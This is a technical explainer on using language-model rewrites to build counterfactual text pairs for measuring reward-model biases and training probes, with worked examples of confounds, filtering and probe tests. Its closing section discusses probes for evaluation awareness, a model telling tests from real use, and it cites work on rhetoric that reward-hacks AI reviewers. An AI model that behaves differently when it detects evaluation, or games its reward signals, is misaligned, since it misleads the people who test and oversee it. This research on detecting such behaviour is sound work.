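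Reber and colleagues illustrate this with film reviews in which the target property is whether the text starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that did, then instructed GPT-4o to change the target property and nothing else.

| Text | Opening words | Starts with a vowel | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | "Great to see some of my favorite stars" | No | −5.6 |
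| Double rewrite | "It was great to see some of my favorite stars" | Yes | −5.6 |

The single comparison gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as if starting with a vowel lowered the review's score by two points. The double comparison gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. GPT-4o corrected the typos in the first rewrite, and the double rewrite kept the corrections.

Changes of meaning can carry over in the same way. In another review, "My girlfriend" became "An ex-girlfriend" and then "My ex-girlfriend". The first rewrite added a break-up, but both rewritten texts contain it.

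### Two assumptions and a theorem

Reber and colleagues divide a text's attributes into the target property $W$, the attributes $Z$ that the editor never affects (such as language), and the attributes $\xi$ that it may affect (such as spelling). They then make two assumptions.

The direction assumption is that $\xi$ comes from the same random distribution after every rewrite, whether the editor was adding the property or removing it. An editor that always corrects every typo satisfies this. The formal version also implies that $\xi$ doesn't depend on the editor's input, so artefacts must not build up from one pass to the next. An editor that adds 3 tokens on every pass breaks this condition, because the double rewrite is 3 tokens longer than the rewrite. The extra length biases the estimated effect of the property in opposite directions for originals that have the property and originals that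 lack it. If the score is linear in length, these errors cancel in the combined estimate only if the two groups are the same size, which is one reason to balance the direction of edits.

The additivity assumption is that the score splits into two separate parts:

$$R=R_{W,Z}(x,W,Z)+R_\xi(x,\xi)$$

A typo must therefore cost the same number of points in a text with the property as in a text without it. Under both assumptions, the expected double comparison for one text is

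$$\big(R_{W,Z}(x,1,Z)+\mathbb{E}[R_\xi]\big)-\big(R_{W,Z}(x,0,Z)+\mathbb{E}[R_\xi]\big)=R_{W,Z}(x,1,Z)-R_{W,Z}(x,0,Z)$$

The artefact term is the same on both sides, so it cancels. The theorem also shows that if the scores are bounded and the texts are an independent random sample from a population that includes both values of the property, RATE's estimates are correct on average. Their typical error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so using four times as many texts halves it. Reber and colleagues present these as sufficient conditions, to show that imperfect rewrites can sometimes give a correct answer. The theorem does not establish that GPT-4o or any other editor meets them.

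In an invented example where the direction assumption fails, formality raises a message's score by 1 point and typos lower it by 2. The editor adds typos when it makes a message informal and corrects them when it makes one formal. A formal message without typos that scores 5 drops to 2 when rewritten as informal, then returns to 5 when rewritten as formal. Both comparisons give an effect of 3 instead of 1. Rewriting twice doesn't remove the error, because typos change along with formality in both rewrites.

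To see why additivity matters, suppose typos lower the score of a formal message by 2 points but don't affect an informal one. A clean formal message scores 6 and a clean informal one 5. With typos, the formal message scores 4 and the informal one still scores 5. If all the originals contain typos and the editor always corrects them, the double comparison gives +1, which is the effect of formality in clean texts, while the true effect in the originals is −1.

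### Tests with a known answer

The typo example comes from an experiment in which Reber and colleagues knew roughly what the true effect should be. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel, and varied the share of misspelled words. FsfairX-LLaMA3, one of the reward models in the RewardExplainer study, scored the texts. Typos should lower its scores, but the true effect of an initial vowel should be close to zero. The naive and single-rewrite estimates grew more negative as the typos increased, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

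The other main experiment correlated length with sentiment. Reber and colleagues replaced the reward model with DistilBERT, a small sentiment classifier, and measured how much length affected its positive score. This effect should also be close to zero. They built datasets of about 9,000 film reviews each, in which the share of long reviews rose from 50% to 100% among positive reviews and fell from 50% to 0% among negative ones. The naive estimate changed sharply as the correlation increased. Both rewrite estimates stayed near zero, although the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards. The second rewrite therefore mattered less than in the typo experiment, which was built around an error that GPT-4o reliably corrects.

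In both experiments the true effect is about zero, so a method that always gave zero would pass. A failed edit can also produce a zero. One review began "Up until the last 20 minutes, I aws thinking". GPT-4o was asked to make it start with a consonant, but the rewrite began "Until the last 20 minutes", and so did the double rewrite. ArmoRM, another reward model, scored the original 0.079, the rewrite 0.109 and the double rewrite 0.110. Comparing the two rewrites removed the effect of the typos, but both start with a vowel, so the difference in their scores is not evidence about the effect of an initial vowel.

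In a third experiment, Reber and colleagues tested helpfulness, a property that should affect the score. They measured its effect on ArmoRM's scores for 5,148 answers while strengthening the correlation between helpfulness and complexity. The naive estimate rose with the correlation, and the double-rewrite estimate was the most stable. This is evidence that RATE resists a changing confound, but it doesn't show that RATE gets the size of the effect right, since nobody knows the true size.

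### Real reward models and the cost of a second rewrite

On several leading reward models, the naive estimates of an attribute's effect were much larger than RATE's for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. NCSOFT designed one of these models to reduce biases in FsfairX-LLaMA3, including its bias toward long answers. RATE's estimates suggest that the new model reduced the length bias less than the naive comparison implies, and that it may have started to penalise complexity.

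Reber and colleagues argue that the well-known length bias of reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. That is plausible, but the true effect is unknown for real models, so the case for RATE's figures rests on its assumptions. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) later used the same double-rewrite procedure and reported a 60.1% preference for the more verbose answer, where 50% would mean no preference. Some length bias therefore seems to remain after the correction.

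Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice with GPT-4o cost about $60, or roughly a quarter of a cent per review, far less than human editing. The second pass can't start until the first is done, but its cost is rarely a good reason to skip it.

### From reward scores to probe data

Comparing an original with its rewrite usually means comparing a person's writing with a language model's. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) shows how easily a probe can detect this difference. The study trained linear probes on the activations of six open models and their post-trained versions to separate human from AI-written German texts. For chat messages cut to 25 words, the median sensitivity was 1.35 standard deviations, meaning a random AI message scores higher than a random human one about 83% of the time. That figure was 97% for newspaper articles and over 99% for textbook summaries. Classifiers that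 used only word frequencies did as well or better.

Rewrites should be harder to detect than the AI messages and articles in this study, which were new texts on the same topics rather than light edits of the human ones. But signs of rewriting are still a confound if they appear only in texts with one label.

When the training pairs consist of a rewrite and its double rewrite, both texts have the editor's style. If the direction assumption holds, each artefact's average change within a pair is zero, so it doesn't contribute to the mean difference. The artefacts also have the same distribution under both labels, so even a trained classifier can't predict the label from them alone.

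Extending this result from reward scores to probes is an inference, because the theorem concerns the average of a single score, and Reber and colleagues tested only reward models and a sentiment classifier. The same algebra works for any one activation, which is also a number computed from the text, but additivity would have to hold for thousands of activations at once. Small departures from the direction assumption could also affect probes more than reward scores, because a trained classifier can use a consistent difference of a token or two that may barely change a reward score.

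Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, come closest to testing this on activations. To make reward models less sensitive to attributes such as length and confidence, they located each attribute using the difference in activations between an answer and its rewrite. For verbosity and for emoji and exclamation marks, they subtracted the change caused by a matched control rewrite from the change caused by the intended rewrite. They also reserved one coordinate of their learned representation for changes shared by all kinds of rewrite, so that these would not count towards any named attribute. They did not test double rewrites or train probes on them.

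Capturing the editor's style in one coordinate is also risky, because the signs of AI writing differ between kinds of text. When Laubrock applied probes trained on newspaper articles to chat messages, the probes tended to rank human messages as more AI-like than the AI ones. A style direction learned from one collection may therefore be wrong for another. Double rewriting does not require finding such a direction.

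The theorem doesn't guarantee that the two rewrites in any one pair differ only in the target property, either. Bharadwaj and colleagues used their pairs one at a time, counting how often a model preferred the changed answer and asking people to judge 100 pairs for each attribute. Suppose a property adds 1 point to every answer's score, and leftover artefacts make the score difference between the two rewrites vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. The average difference is still 1 point, but the answer with the property scores higher in only about 69% of pairs. A researcher who needs each pair to be minimal, for example to examine a few closely, still has to check each one.

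### When the first rewrite loses too much

The second rewrite has only the first rewrite to work from. In one example from Reber and colleagues, GPT-4o was asked to make a summary of treatment options for anxiety less helpful and wrote "There are pills and talking." When asked to make this more helpful, it asked for more details. ArmoRM scored the original 0.164, the rewrite 0.047 and the double rewrite 0.040. The estimated effect of helpfulness is therefore +0.117 when the rewrite is compared with the original, and −0.007 when it is compared with the double rewrite. The second estimate is surely further from the truth.

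In a probe's training data, that request for details would be labeled "helpful". The check on the target property therefore has to confirm that the first rewrite has the new value and that the second has the old one. If each rewrite passes 90% of the time, independently, only 81% of the pairs are usable.

Rewriting the same original twice in parallel avoids this loss, because neither version depends on the other. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) does this with scientific papers. It has the same model rewrite each paper in two opposite rhetorical directions, then compares the two results. A drawback is that the editor may have to strengthen a property the text already has. For example, an editor asked to make a positive review positive might turn mild praise into gushing.

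Yang and colleagues instead use a neutral paraphrase as the control. They measure what share of the tokens a targeted edit changes, then have a language model paraphrase the original while changing about the same share. On 919 medical exam questions, swapping the patient's gender changed DeepSeek-R1's answer in 14.9% of cases, and paraphrasing one sentence changed it in 14.1%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. For probe data, a paraphrase could replace the original, so that an editor has rewritten both texts in a pair once. But an editor asked to paraphrase may leave different traces from one asked to change the sentiment.

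### Comparing the original with its double rewrite

The original and the double rewrite should have the same value of the target property, so a consistent difference between them points to rewriting artefacts. Reber and colleagues made this comparison with answers from a dialogue dataset, using GPT-4o to change each answer's sentiment and then to change it back. ArmoRM's scores for the double rewrites were distributed differently from its scores for the originals, although the second rewrite was meant to restore the original sentiment.

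Someone preparing probe data can also compare originals with double rewrites on side-effect measures such as length and reading grade. A classifier trained to tell the two apart could reveal artefacts that nobody thought to measure. If the classifier uses activations from the model under study, its accuracy roughly indicates how strong a cue rewriting would be for a probe trained on original–rewrite pairs.

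Some differences between the original and the double rewrite come from wrong labels rather than from side effects of the editor's style. Reber and colleagues found that rewriting for sentiment goes wrong when the original has none. A neutral question about folding clothes "so that they're always the same size" was labeled "negative", and its double rewrite asked about folding them so that they were "annoyingly the same size". A recommendation of bouillabaisse, also labeled "negative", called it a "great" example of a seafood soup in the original, a "wonderful" one in the first rewrite and a "disappointing" one in the second. The scores were 0.100, 0.102 and 0.051. The final drop comes mostly from negative sentiment that the original didn't have and that the editor added to match the label.

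A close match between the original and the double rewrite can also be misleading. If the editor makes a side change in the first rewrite and undoes it in the second, the comparison won't show it, as in the invented example where the message went from 5 to 2 and back to 5. Something similar happened to an answer about what a degree in criminal justice is "able to" provide. Asked for a negative version, GPT-4o changed "able to" to "unable to", which alters the factual claim as well as the tone. The double rewrite restored the positive claim, and the scores went from 0.107 to 0.039 and back to 0.109. The first and last scores nearly match, but the pair used for training would differ in what it claims about the degree.

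An unchanged copy gets a perfect result here, as it does on side-effect measures. For one summary of a Bible story, the original, the rewrite and the rewrite of that rewrite all scored 0.15391 and open with the same sentences, so GPT-4o had probably returned the text unchanged both times. Comparing the first rewrite with the original would catch unchanged copies.

Comparing the original with the double rewrite also can't show whether the artefacts all appeared on the first pass or built up over both. A third rewrite could distinguish these cases, because it should have the same value of the target property as the first rewrite. If the third rewrite is still longer or more polished than the first, the editor adds artefacts on every pass, and the direction assumption fails.

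## Discarding, balancing and supplementing pairs

The checks described so far show, for each pair, whether a judge accepted the edit, how large the edit was and which off-target attributes it changed. To turn checked pairs into training data, a researcher has to decide which ones to discard and whether the rest are still balanced. Discarding bad pairs can create a confound even when every remaining pair has passed every check.

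### Writing the acceptance rules in advance

Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, set out acceptance rules in a form that suits probe data, although their edits do the opposite of a counterfactual edit, changing an off-target attribute where the quality being judged should stay the same. They combine the scores of several language-model judges and use the edits to test how much those scores depend on formatting, wordiness or style. The specification for each type of edit gives the attribute and the part of the text to change, the rule for changing it, and the constraints a pair must meet.

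The rule can be a short program or an instruction to a language model. A program might put a quotation marker in front of every line, and the only check then is that the letters stay the same. Every model-written rewrite must keep all the numbers and the same count of negations, and must not add web addresses. Limits on word overlap and length depend on the type of edit, as in these examples.

| Type of edit | Minimum word overlap | Length relative to the original |
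|---|---|---|
| Concision | 0.55 | 0.55 to 0.92 |
| Verbosity | 0.60 | 1.15 to 2.00 |
| Hedging | 0.70 | 0.95 to 1.40 |
| Informality | 0.60 | 0.80 to 1.30 |

Word overlap here is the number of distinct content words that appear in both texts, divided by the number that appear in either. If a rewrite keeps 12 of the original's 20 distinct content words and adds none, the overlap is 12/20 = 0.60. If it also adds four, the overlap is 12/24 = 0.50, which is too low for a concision edit to pass.

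The length limits for concision and verbosity also exclude unchanged copies, which have a length ratio of 1. The hedging limits don't, and they allow a text to grow by 40% but shrink by only 5%. That is reasonable for edits that insert words like "perhaps", but a hedging probe trained on the accepted pairs could partly learn length.

Such checks can miss a change in how strong the praise is. One restaurant review says "I love the outside patio and bar area", while its shortened version, which passed every check, calls the same area "nice". Shin and Sala acknowledge that their checks do not guarantee that the judged quality stays the same.

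The same three-part specification works for counterfactual edits. For the earlier message to Sam, the attribute to change could be formal word choice, the rule could be the editing prompt, and the requirements could be the same names, no new greeting and a length ratio between 0.9 and 1.1. The version that began "Dear Sam, I hope you are well" would fail because its ratio is 1.64. But also requiring all digits to stay would exclude any version that wrote "Q3" as "third-quarter", which is a legitimate formal wording.

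Long texts are also less likely to pass strict checks. On a dataset of research papers, Shin and Sala's model-written rewrites failed the number check, leaving only structural changes made by a program. If an editor has an independent 99% chance of preserving each number, a text with five numbers passes 95% of the time, but a paper with 100 numbers passes only 37% of the time.

### Four filters in a row

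Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLexSteer*, show how much material a series of filters can remove. They build steering vectors from lists of clues instead of edited texts. One list suggests "bank" (money, finance, teller, account) and its partner suggests "treasury" (money, finance, bonds, reserve). GPT-4o writes 500 such pairs of lists for each pair of words, and four filters follow:

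- A program drops pairs that contain either word, a near-synonym of one of them or an empty word such as "thing", and pairs whose lists differ in length by more than two tokens.
- GPT-4o answers six yes-or-no questions about each pair, such as whether the shared clues fit both words. It does this three times, and a pair stays only if every answer is favourable.
- A logistic regression classifier has to separate the two kinds of list using the activations of the model to be steered. The required score is an AUC of 0.70, which means that a random list for the target word scores higher than a random list for the other word at least 70% of the time.
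- A last step merges near-duplicates.

About 130 of the 500 pairs remain. The first filter removes roughly 18%, so most of the losses come later. GPT-4o writes and checks the lists, so the second filter probably misses errors that GPT-4o makes in both roles. Wang and colleagues note in *Truth or Twist?* that using one model for both jobs has become more common in work on counterfactuals.

The AutoLexSteer study also applied the method to behaviour, for example to steer a model from flattery towards honesty. The check for near-synonyms removes clues that would give away the answer in a guessing game, such as "truthful" for "honest". But it was also removing "truthful" from contrasts meant to capture honesty, where the word is a good clue. Wang and colleagues switched off this check, kept the others and ended up with about 165 pairs of lists for each pair of behaviours.

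VoirDire's rule on negations would cause the same problem in a sentiment dataset, because it would reject changing "It is great for kids" to "It is not great for kids". A check that protects one property can reject legitimate changes to another, so researchers should review every check when they switch to a new target property.

The separability filter had the largest effect on steering. A GPT-4o judge gave scores from 0 to 2 for how well the vectors moved sentences towards the target word. The average score was 1.28 with all four filters and 0.84 without the separability filter, while removing any other filter left it at 1.11 or higher.

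This filter is much less suitable for probe data. It keeps contrasts that the model separates for any reason, including a confound. If one set of lists contained only nouns and the other whole definitions, a classifier would separate them easily. High probe accuracy on the surviving pairs would also result partly from the selection, so it would be weak evidence that the model represents the property.

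### What balancing the direction of edits achieves

Editing in both directions can remove some artefacts that the filters miss. Suppose an editor changes the activations by the same vector $a$ whenever it rewrites a text, in addition to the effect $\tau$ of the target property. If it adds the property, the rewritten text is the one with the property, and the difference between the text with the property and the text without it is $\tau+a$. If it removes the property, the rewritten text is the one without it, and the difference is $\tau-a$. When a share $p$ of the pairs come from additions, the mean difference is

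$$\bar d = p(\tau+a)+(1-p)(\tau-a)=\tau+(2p-1)\,a$$

If every edit adds the property, $p$ is 1 and the whole artefact remains. If half of the originals have the property and half lack it, $p$ is 0.5 and the artefact cancels. A split of 60 to 40 leaves a fifth of it. For the editor that always adds 8 tokens, the remainder is 1.6 tokens, which tilts the toy probe by about 5 degrees instead of 22.

Balancing also works with more than two labels. For their inference data, Kaushik and colleagues sampled equal numbers of originals with each of the three labels and asked workers to revise each hypothesis twice, once towards each of the other labels. If every revision succeeds, each label has twice as many revised texts as originals, so signs of revision don't help to predict the label.

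The cancellation depends on the artefact being the same in both directions. If its average is $\bar a_+$ when the editor adds the property and $\bar a_-$ when it removes it, a balanced set has

$$\bar d=\tau+\tfrac12\,(\bar a_+-\bar a_-)$$

The two averages can differ even if the editor behaves consistently, because the artefact may depend on the source text. Suppose an editor corrects every typo, and originals contain an average of 4 typos if they have the property and 2 if they don't. When the editor adds the property, the edited text has the property and, on average, 2 fewer typos than the original. When it removes the property, the original has the property and, on average, 4 more typos than the edited text. Averaged over the two directions, texts with the property have (−2 + 4)/2 = 1 more typo than their partners.

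Because this editor corrects typos, half of the imbalance in typos between the two groups of originals carries over into the pairs. If the editor had left typos alone, both texts in each pair would have had the same number. Correcting the typos in the originals before editing would prevent the imbalance, and so would comparing each rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite, as RATE does.

### How filtering creates a confound

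A dataset can start with balanced edit directions and lose that balance when failed edits are discarded. In an invented example, a researcher has 1,000 originals. Half have the target property and half lack it. Within each group, half the texts are short (40 tokens) and half are long (300 tokens). The editor makes every text 10% shorter, and the length check allows a change of up to 15%.

| Original | Edit | Attempted | Accepted |
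|---|---|---|---|
| Short | adds the property | 250 | 225 |
| Short | removes the property | 250 | 225 |
| Long | adds the property | 250 | 200 |
| Long | removes the property | 250 | 100 |

Removing the property from long texts fails most often, but no accepted pair breaks the length limit.

Before filtering, the shortening cancels because each length group has as many additions as removals. After filtering, the long texts have 100 more additions than removals. In each of these extra pairs, the text with the property is 30 tokens shorter than its partner. Over all 750 accepted pairs, texts with the property are therefore 100 × 30 / 750 = 4 tokens shorter on average. In the toy example, this difference, caused entirely by the filter, tilts the probe by about 11 degrees.

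Balancing only the totals doesn't fix this. The accepted set has 425 additions and 325 removals, so the researcher might discard 100 additions at random. About 153 of the remaining additions would be in long texts, compared with 100 of the removals, and texts with the property would still be about 2 tokens shorter on average. Discarding 100 additions only from the long texts brings the difference to zero. Both methods leave 650 pairs.

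Weighting can restore the balance between the four groups without discarding good pairs. If each pair's weight is 1 divided by the acceptance rate of its row, a long removal counts 2.5 times and a short pair about 1.1 times. The groups then have equal total weight, as they did before filtering. Unequal weights make averages noisier, so averages over the 750 pairs are only about as precise as those over 670 equally weighted pairs.

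Neither method can recover kinds of text that always fail. *EDIT* (2026), which trains language models to grade answers by a set of rules, has a severe version of this problem. It rewrites a faulty step in the model's reasoning and keeps the result only if it leads to the correct mark. The paper reports that 62.8% of the incorrect gradings in one dataset and 76.4% in another produced no corrected example, and acknowledges a selection bias towards repairable cases. In the invented example, the long texts that survive removal may mention the property only once, and giving them more weight doesn't supply texts that mention it in every paragraph.

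When an edit fails, the researcher has to discard its original too. If the researcher kept all 1,000 originals and added the 750 accepted edits, long texts would make up 49% of the texts with the property but only 42% of those without it. Length would then be a confound even if the editor never changed a text's length.

Retrying failed edits until they pass reduces the number of missing pairs, but it can create a different imbalance. If long removals need more attempts, and each attempt rewrites more of the text, the texts without the property will show more signs of editing.

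### Adding pairs in which the label stays the same

If an off-target difference remains, a researcher can add pairs that vary the off-target attribute and keep the target property fixed, so both texts in a pair get the same label. For example, the added pairs in a formality dataset might include short and long versions of one formal message and of one informal message.

In the toy example where the versions with the property are 8 tokens longer and length otherwise varies little, the trained classifier's direction was 84 degrees off the target axis. Suppose half of the training texts come from label-preserving pairs, with the same average length under both labels and a standard deviation of 40 tokens. The average length difference falls from 8 tokens to 4, and length varies far more within each class. The same formula then gives a direction about 6 degrees off. A probe built from the class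 means benefits only from the smaller average difference, and its direction goes from 22 degrees off to 11.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses both kinds of pair to train reward models. Its method, Crome, has Gemini 2.0 Flash identify five attributes that make an answer good, such as accuracy and completeness, then rewrite answers to be better or worse on one of them. Gemini improves the lower-ranked answers in the original preference data and degrades the higher-ranked ones, so the rewritten answer is the better one in some pairs and the worse one in others. Crome also adds neutral pairs, in which neither answer should win.

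For a neutral pair, training minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{tie}}=-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two answers' scores and $\sigma$ is the function that converts it into a probability of winning. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal. It rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2, whichever answer is ahead.

Crome's main method for making neutral pairs takes two answers to one question and presents them, unedited, with an unrelated question. Both answers are now equally useless, so a reward model that still scores one higher must be responding to something else, such as length or bullet points. This works because an answer's quality depends on the question. Changing the question would not change a message's formality, so the same method would not produce label-preserving pairs for a formality probe.

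Srivastava and colleagues tested two other kinds of neutral pair that are closer to what a probe needs. One pairs an answer with a paraphrase. The other rewrites the worse of two answers to match the better one in quality while keeping its own style. They warn that a paraphrase can accidentally change the quality too, and that the matching in the second method is imperfect. For probe data, a judge therefore has to check that the target property stayed the same in these pairs. For example, giving the original and weakened versions of the restaurant praise the same label would teach a probe for strength of sentiment to ignore part of its target.

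All versions of Crome with neutral pairs were more robust than the version without them. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the main version scored 72.7% on a benchmark of answers altered in ways meant to preserve their meaning, such as added typos or quotation marks, compared with 60.0% for ordinary training. On held-out pairs from the original dataset, it scored 74.0% and ordinary training scored 74.6%, so testing only on those pairs would not have shown the improvement. The main version also trained on improved and degraded answers, so its gain over ordinary training can't all be attributed to the neutral pairs.

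Crome's last filter works in the opposite direction to AutoLexSteer's separability filter. It uses a reward model trained on the original data and discards new pairs for which that model's prediction is already close to the correct probability. If the correct probability is 1, for example, it drops a pair the model scores at 0.9 and keeps one it scores at 0.6. Before filtering, the added pairs amounted to about 11 times the original data. After this and other checks, the whole training set is about 3.5 times the size of the original.

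Keeping only the difficult pairs makes training more efficient, but it can also concentrate wrong labels, because a mislabelled pair looks difficult when the model judges it correctly. Suppose 50 of 1,000 new pairs are mislabelled, and the filter keeps 40% of the correctly labelled pairs and 90% of the mislabelled ones. The share of wrong labels rises from 5% to 45/425, or 10.6%.

#### Choosing what to hold fixed

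Which pairs count as label-preserving depends on how the target property is defined. An example in Crome includes format and conciseness among the attributes that make an answer good, while VoirDire treats formatting and wordiness as distractions. Both choices can be right for their purpose, but a pair that teaches one scoring model to ignore bullet points would be mislabeled for a model that should take formatting into account. Label-preserving pairs also should not vary anything that must change with the target property. For example, a gender probe trained on label-preserving pairs that differ in their pronouns would learn to ignore pronouns.

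The added pairs may not have to match the remaining confound exactly. Shin and Sala use their pairs to find weights $w$ for the judges' scores, with a penalty on

$$w^{\top}\bar G\,w,\qquad \bar G=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Delta_i\Delta_i^{\top}$$

where $\Delta_i$ lists how much each judge's score changed in pair $i$ and $M$ is the number of pairs. The penalty is the average squared change in the combined score. In one test, they made pairs with numbered lists, panels or icons and measured sensitivity to a different style of rich formatting. These pairs achieved 72% to 81% of the improvement that pairs with the tested style gave. They also worked about as well against invented references as pairs made with such references did.

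This is encouraging, but the test used scores from only ten judges. Different off-target attributes can much more easily affect separate directions in a space of 4,096 activations, so for a probe it is safer to vary the attribute that actually remains unbalanced.

### What the documentation should report

In the invented example, 75% of all edits passed but only 40% of the long removals did, a problem that a single acceptance rate would hide. A dataset's documentation should give its figures separately for each direction of editing. The main table for this example, with invented reasons and audit results, could look like this.

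| | Adds the property | Removes the property |
|---|---|---|
| Edits attempted | 500 | 500 |
| Rejected, property unchanged | 45 | 130 |
| Rejected, too much changed | 20 | 35 |
| Rejected, unnatural text | 10 | 10 |
| Accepted | 425 | 325 |
| Wrong labels in a human audit | 2 of 100 | 9 of 100 |

This shows that most failed removals left the property in place, and that the judge probably accepted a few more such failures. Readers would also need the acceptance rates by length, because only the long texts in this dataset are imbalanced.

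Counts of rejection reasons are easy to misread if filters run one after another, because each pair counts only toward the first filter it fails. Running every check on every pair avoids this and shows which checks reject the same pairs. Publishing examples of the pairs each check rejected also helps people who want to reuse the data for a different property spot a check that removes words like "truthful".

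For the accepted pairs, the documentation should list the average signed difference in each measured off-target attribute, with its interval, calculated after any balancing or weighting. It should also compare the accepted texts with the originals. *Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA* (2021) made this kind of comparison and found that the generated questions were even more biased towards popular question types than the original data.

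A description of the audit should include how the researcher drew the sample, what the raters saw, how often they agreed and how they could mark unclear cases. Kaushik and colleagues read every revised film review over four weeks and rejected any that still had the original sentiment, but few automatically edited datasets are small enough for that. If the audit covers only a sample, the errors it finds should count towards the estimated error rate even after someone has corrected those pairs, because the unread pairs presumably contain similar errors.

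## Testing the trained probe

The checks on texts cover only attributes that someone thought to measure, but a probe can combine small differences across thousands of activations. Suppose an unmeasured side change shifts the activations by 0.2 standard deviations along each of 100 independent directions. A classifier using one direction would be right 54% of the time, while one using all 100 would be right 84% of the time.

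A researcher therefore has to test the probe as well as the pairs. Most of the useful tests need texts in which the suspected confound no longer correlates with the label.

### Training on random labels

A researcher can test the training procedure, rather than the texts, by assigning the labels at random, training a new probe and checking whether its accuracy on held-out texts falls to chance. This test is useful because a linear probe on 4,096 activations can usually fit any labels, even random ones, on a training set of up to about 4,000 texts, and mistakes in setting up the evaluation can let this overfitting inflate the test scores. If the texts are paired, swapping the labels in a random half of the pairs keeps one text with each label in every pair.

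Li, Wu and Cui (2026), in *Verifiable but Not Predictable*, describe a mistake of this type in a pilot study that they retracted. They tried to predict the number of propositions (minimal units of meaning) in a sentence from its embedding. They predicted the count for each of 48 sentences with a model fitted to the other 47, but they had first rescaled the embeddings using statistics from all 48. With so few sentences in so many dimensions, the fitted model could nearly reproduce the held-out answer. The pilot made an encoder from 2021 look far worse than a modern one, whereas the corrected study found it about as good. Testing with random labels would probably have exposed the fault, since a procedure that reproduces held-out answers for purely geometric reasons should reproduce random ones too.

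Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues (2026), in *CG-Probes*, used random labels to test probes that measure the risk in cancer patients' questions. They built the probes from mean differences, as usual, but used the output of embedding models rather than a chat model's internal activations. The three probes grade medical urgency, psychological urgency and topic sensitivity from 0 to 2. For the two urgency probes, Gemini 3.5 Flash rewrote real Czech search queries to be more urgent, with instructions to preserve their length and register. When Řeháček and colleagues shuffled the grades, the probes' macro-F1 (an accuracy measure that gives each grade equal weight) fell by 0.32, 0.49 and 0.37, to chance for all three.

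Passing the shuffled-label test is no evidence against confounds, because shuffling breaks the label's link with the confound as well as its link with the target property. If every formal text in a dataset is longer than its informal partner, a probe that detects only length will pass, because it picks the right text in every pair with the real labels and in about half the pairs with shuffled ones.

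In an example with real data, a topic-sensitivity probe passed its test even though topic explained 81% of the variance in its scores, compared with 12% for the medical-urgency probe and 22% for the psychological-urgency probe. An editor can make a query about diarrhoea more urgent without changing its topic, but making the topic more or less sensitive usually means changing it. Řeháček and colleagues therefore had no matched pairs for this probe. They compared 82% of the most sensitive queries with the average of all the least sensitive ones, which were administrative questions, and they conclude that the probe learned to distinguish clinical topics from administrative ones.

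### Comparing an edit with a paraphrase

Editing the text and measuring how the probe's score changes reveals more about confounds. Řeháček and colleagues changed only the grade of some queries and paraphrased others without changing the grade. Changing the grade moved the score 3.7 times as far as paraphrasing did for medical urgency and 6.2 times as far for psychological urgency, and the score moved in the expected direction in 94% to 99% of cases. For topic sensitivity, the ratio was only 1.9, and the score moved in the expected direction in 78% of cases. Unlike the test with random labels, this test distinguished the weak topic sensitivity probe from the other two.

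The ratio depends heavily on what the paraphrases change. In the toy example where formal versions are 8 tokens longer, the trained classifier had weights of (1, 10) and was effectively a length detector. An edit that adds the property and 8 tokens raises its score by 1 + 10 × 0.4 = 5. A paraphrase that adds one token raises it by 0.5, so the ratio is 10, better than that of either urgency probe. If the paraphrase also adds 8 tokens, it raises the score by 4 and the ratio falls to 1.25.

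A paraphrase can therefore show that a probe relies on an attribute only if the paraphrase changes that attribute about as much as the edits do. The figure for direction has the same weakness, because the toy length detector's output moves the right way whenever the edit adds tokens. Řeháček and colleagues warn that consistent differences in length, register or generation style could build up in a probe's direction.

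A probe that had learned only Gemini's style would do badly on text written by people, so real queries provide separate evidence. On 90 real queries, the probes' agreement with oncologists' grades was 0.65 for medical urgency and 0.81 for psychological urgency, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Two oncologists agreed with each other at 0.78 and 0.96, respectively. The probes' figures are somewhat optimistic because Řeháček and colleagues used these same queries to choose the best embedding model and instruction for each probe. The search logs also contained only two queries with suicidal intent, so the top of the psychological scale is almost untested on real text.

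### Crossing format with the label

If a researcher suspects a confound, the most direct test is to build texts in which the confound and the label disagree. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (March 2026) does this for probes meant to detect evaluation awareness, a language model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. Researchers often train such probes to separate benchmark questions from real users' messages. But benchmark questions also have a rigid format, such as four lettered options, while users write freely.

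The study used four groups of prompts to separate purpose from format:

- benchmark questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which cover general knowledge, school science and arithmetic;
- casual user messages, taken from the first turns of conversations in the ShareGPT collection;
- user messages in benchmark format, made by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the casual ones as multiple-choice questions or structured problems;
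- casual test prompts, which are the first lines of dialogues in MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about conversations.

Before matching, the median length was 248 characters for the benchmark questions and 113 for the casual user messages. The study divided the range of lengths into 30 bins and drew equal numbers from both groups in each bin, which left 1,076 prompts per group. The standard probe was trained on these two groups, so length could do little to help it tell them apart. A second probe was trained on all four groups, so that both formats appeared under both labels. Both probes were logistic regressions on the last token's activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

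The table shows the share of each group that the probes labelled "evaluation" at layer 24. A correct probe would score near 100% in the first two columns and near 0% in the last two.

| Training data | Benchmark questions | Casual test prompts | Casual user messages | User messages in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and casual user messages | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
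| All four groups | 98.5% | 100% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's labels tracked format almost perfectly. It labelled 94.5% of the rewritten user messages "evaluation" and missed every casual test prompt. Results at the other layers were nearly identical. When DeepSeek rewrote the casual messages in an academic tone but kept them free-form, the probe labelled almost none of them "evaluation", so formal language did not cause the pattern.

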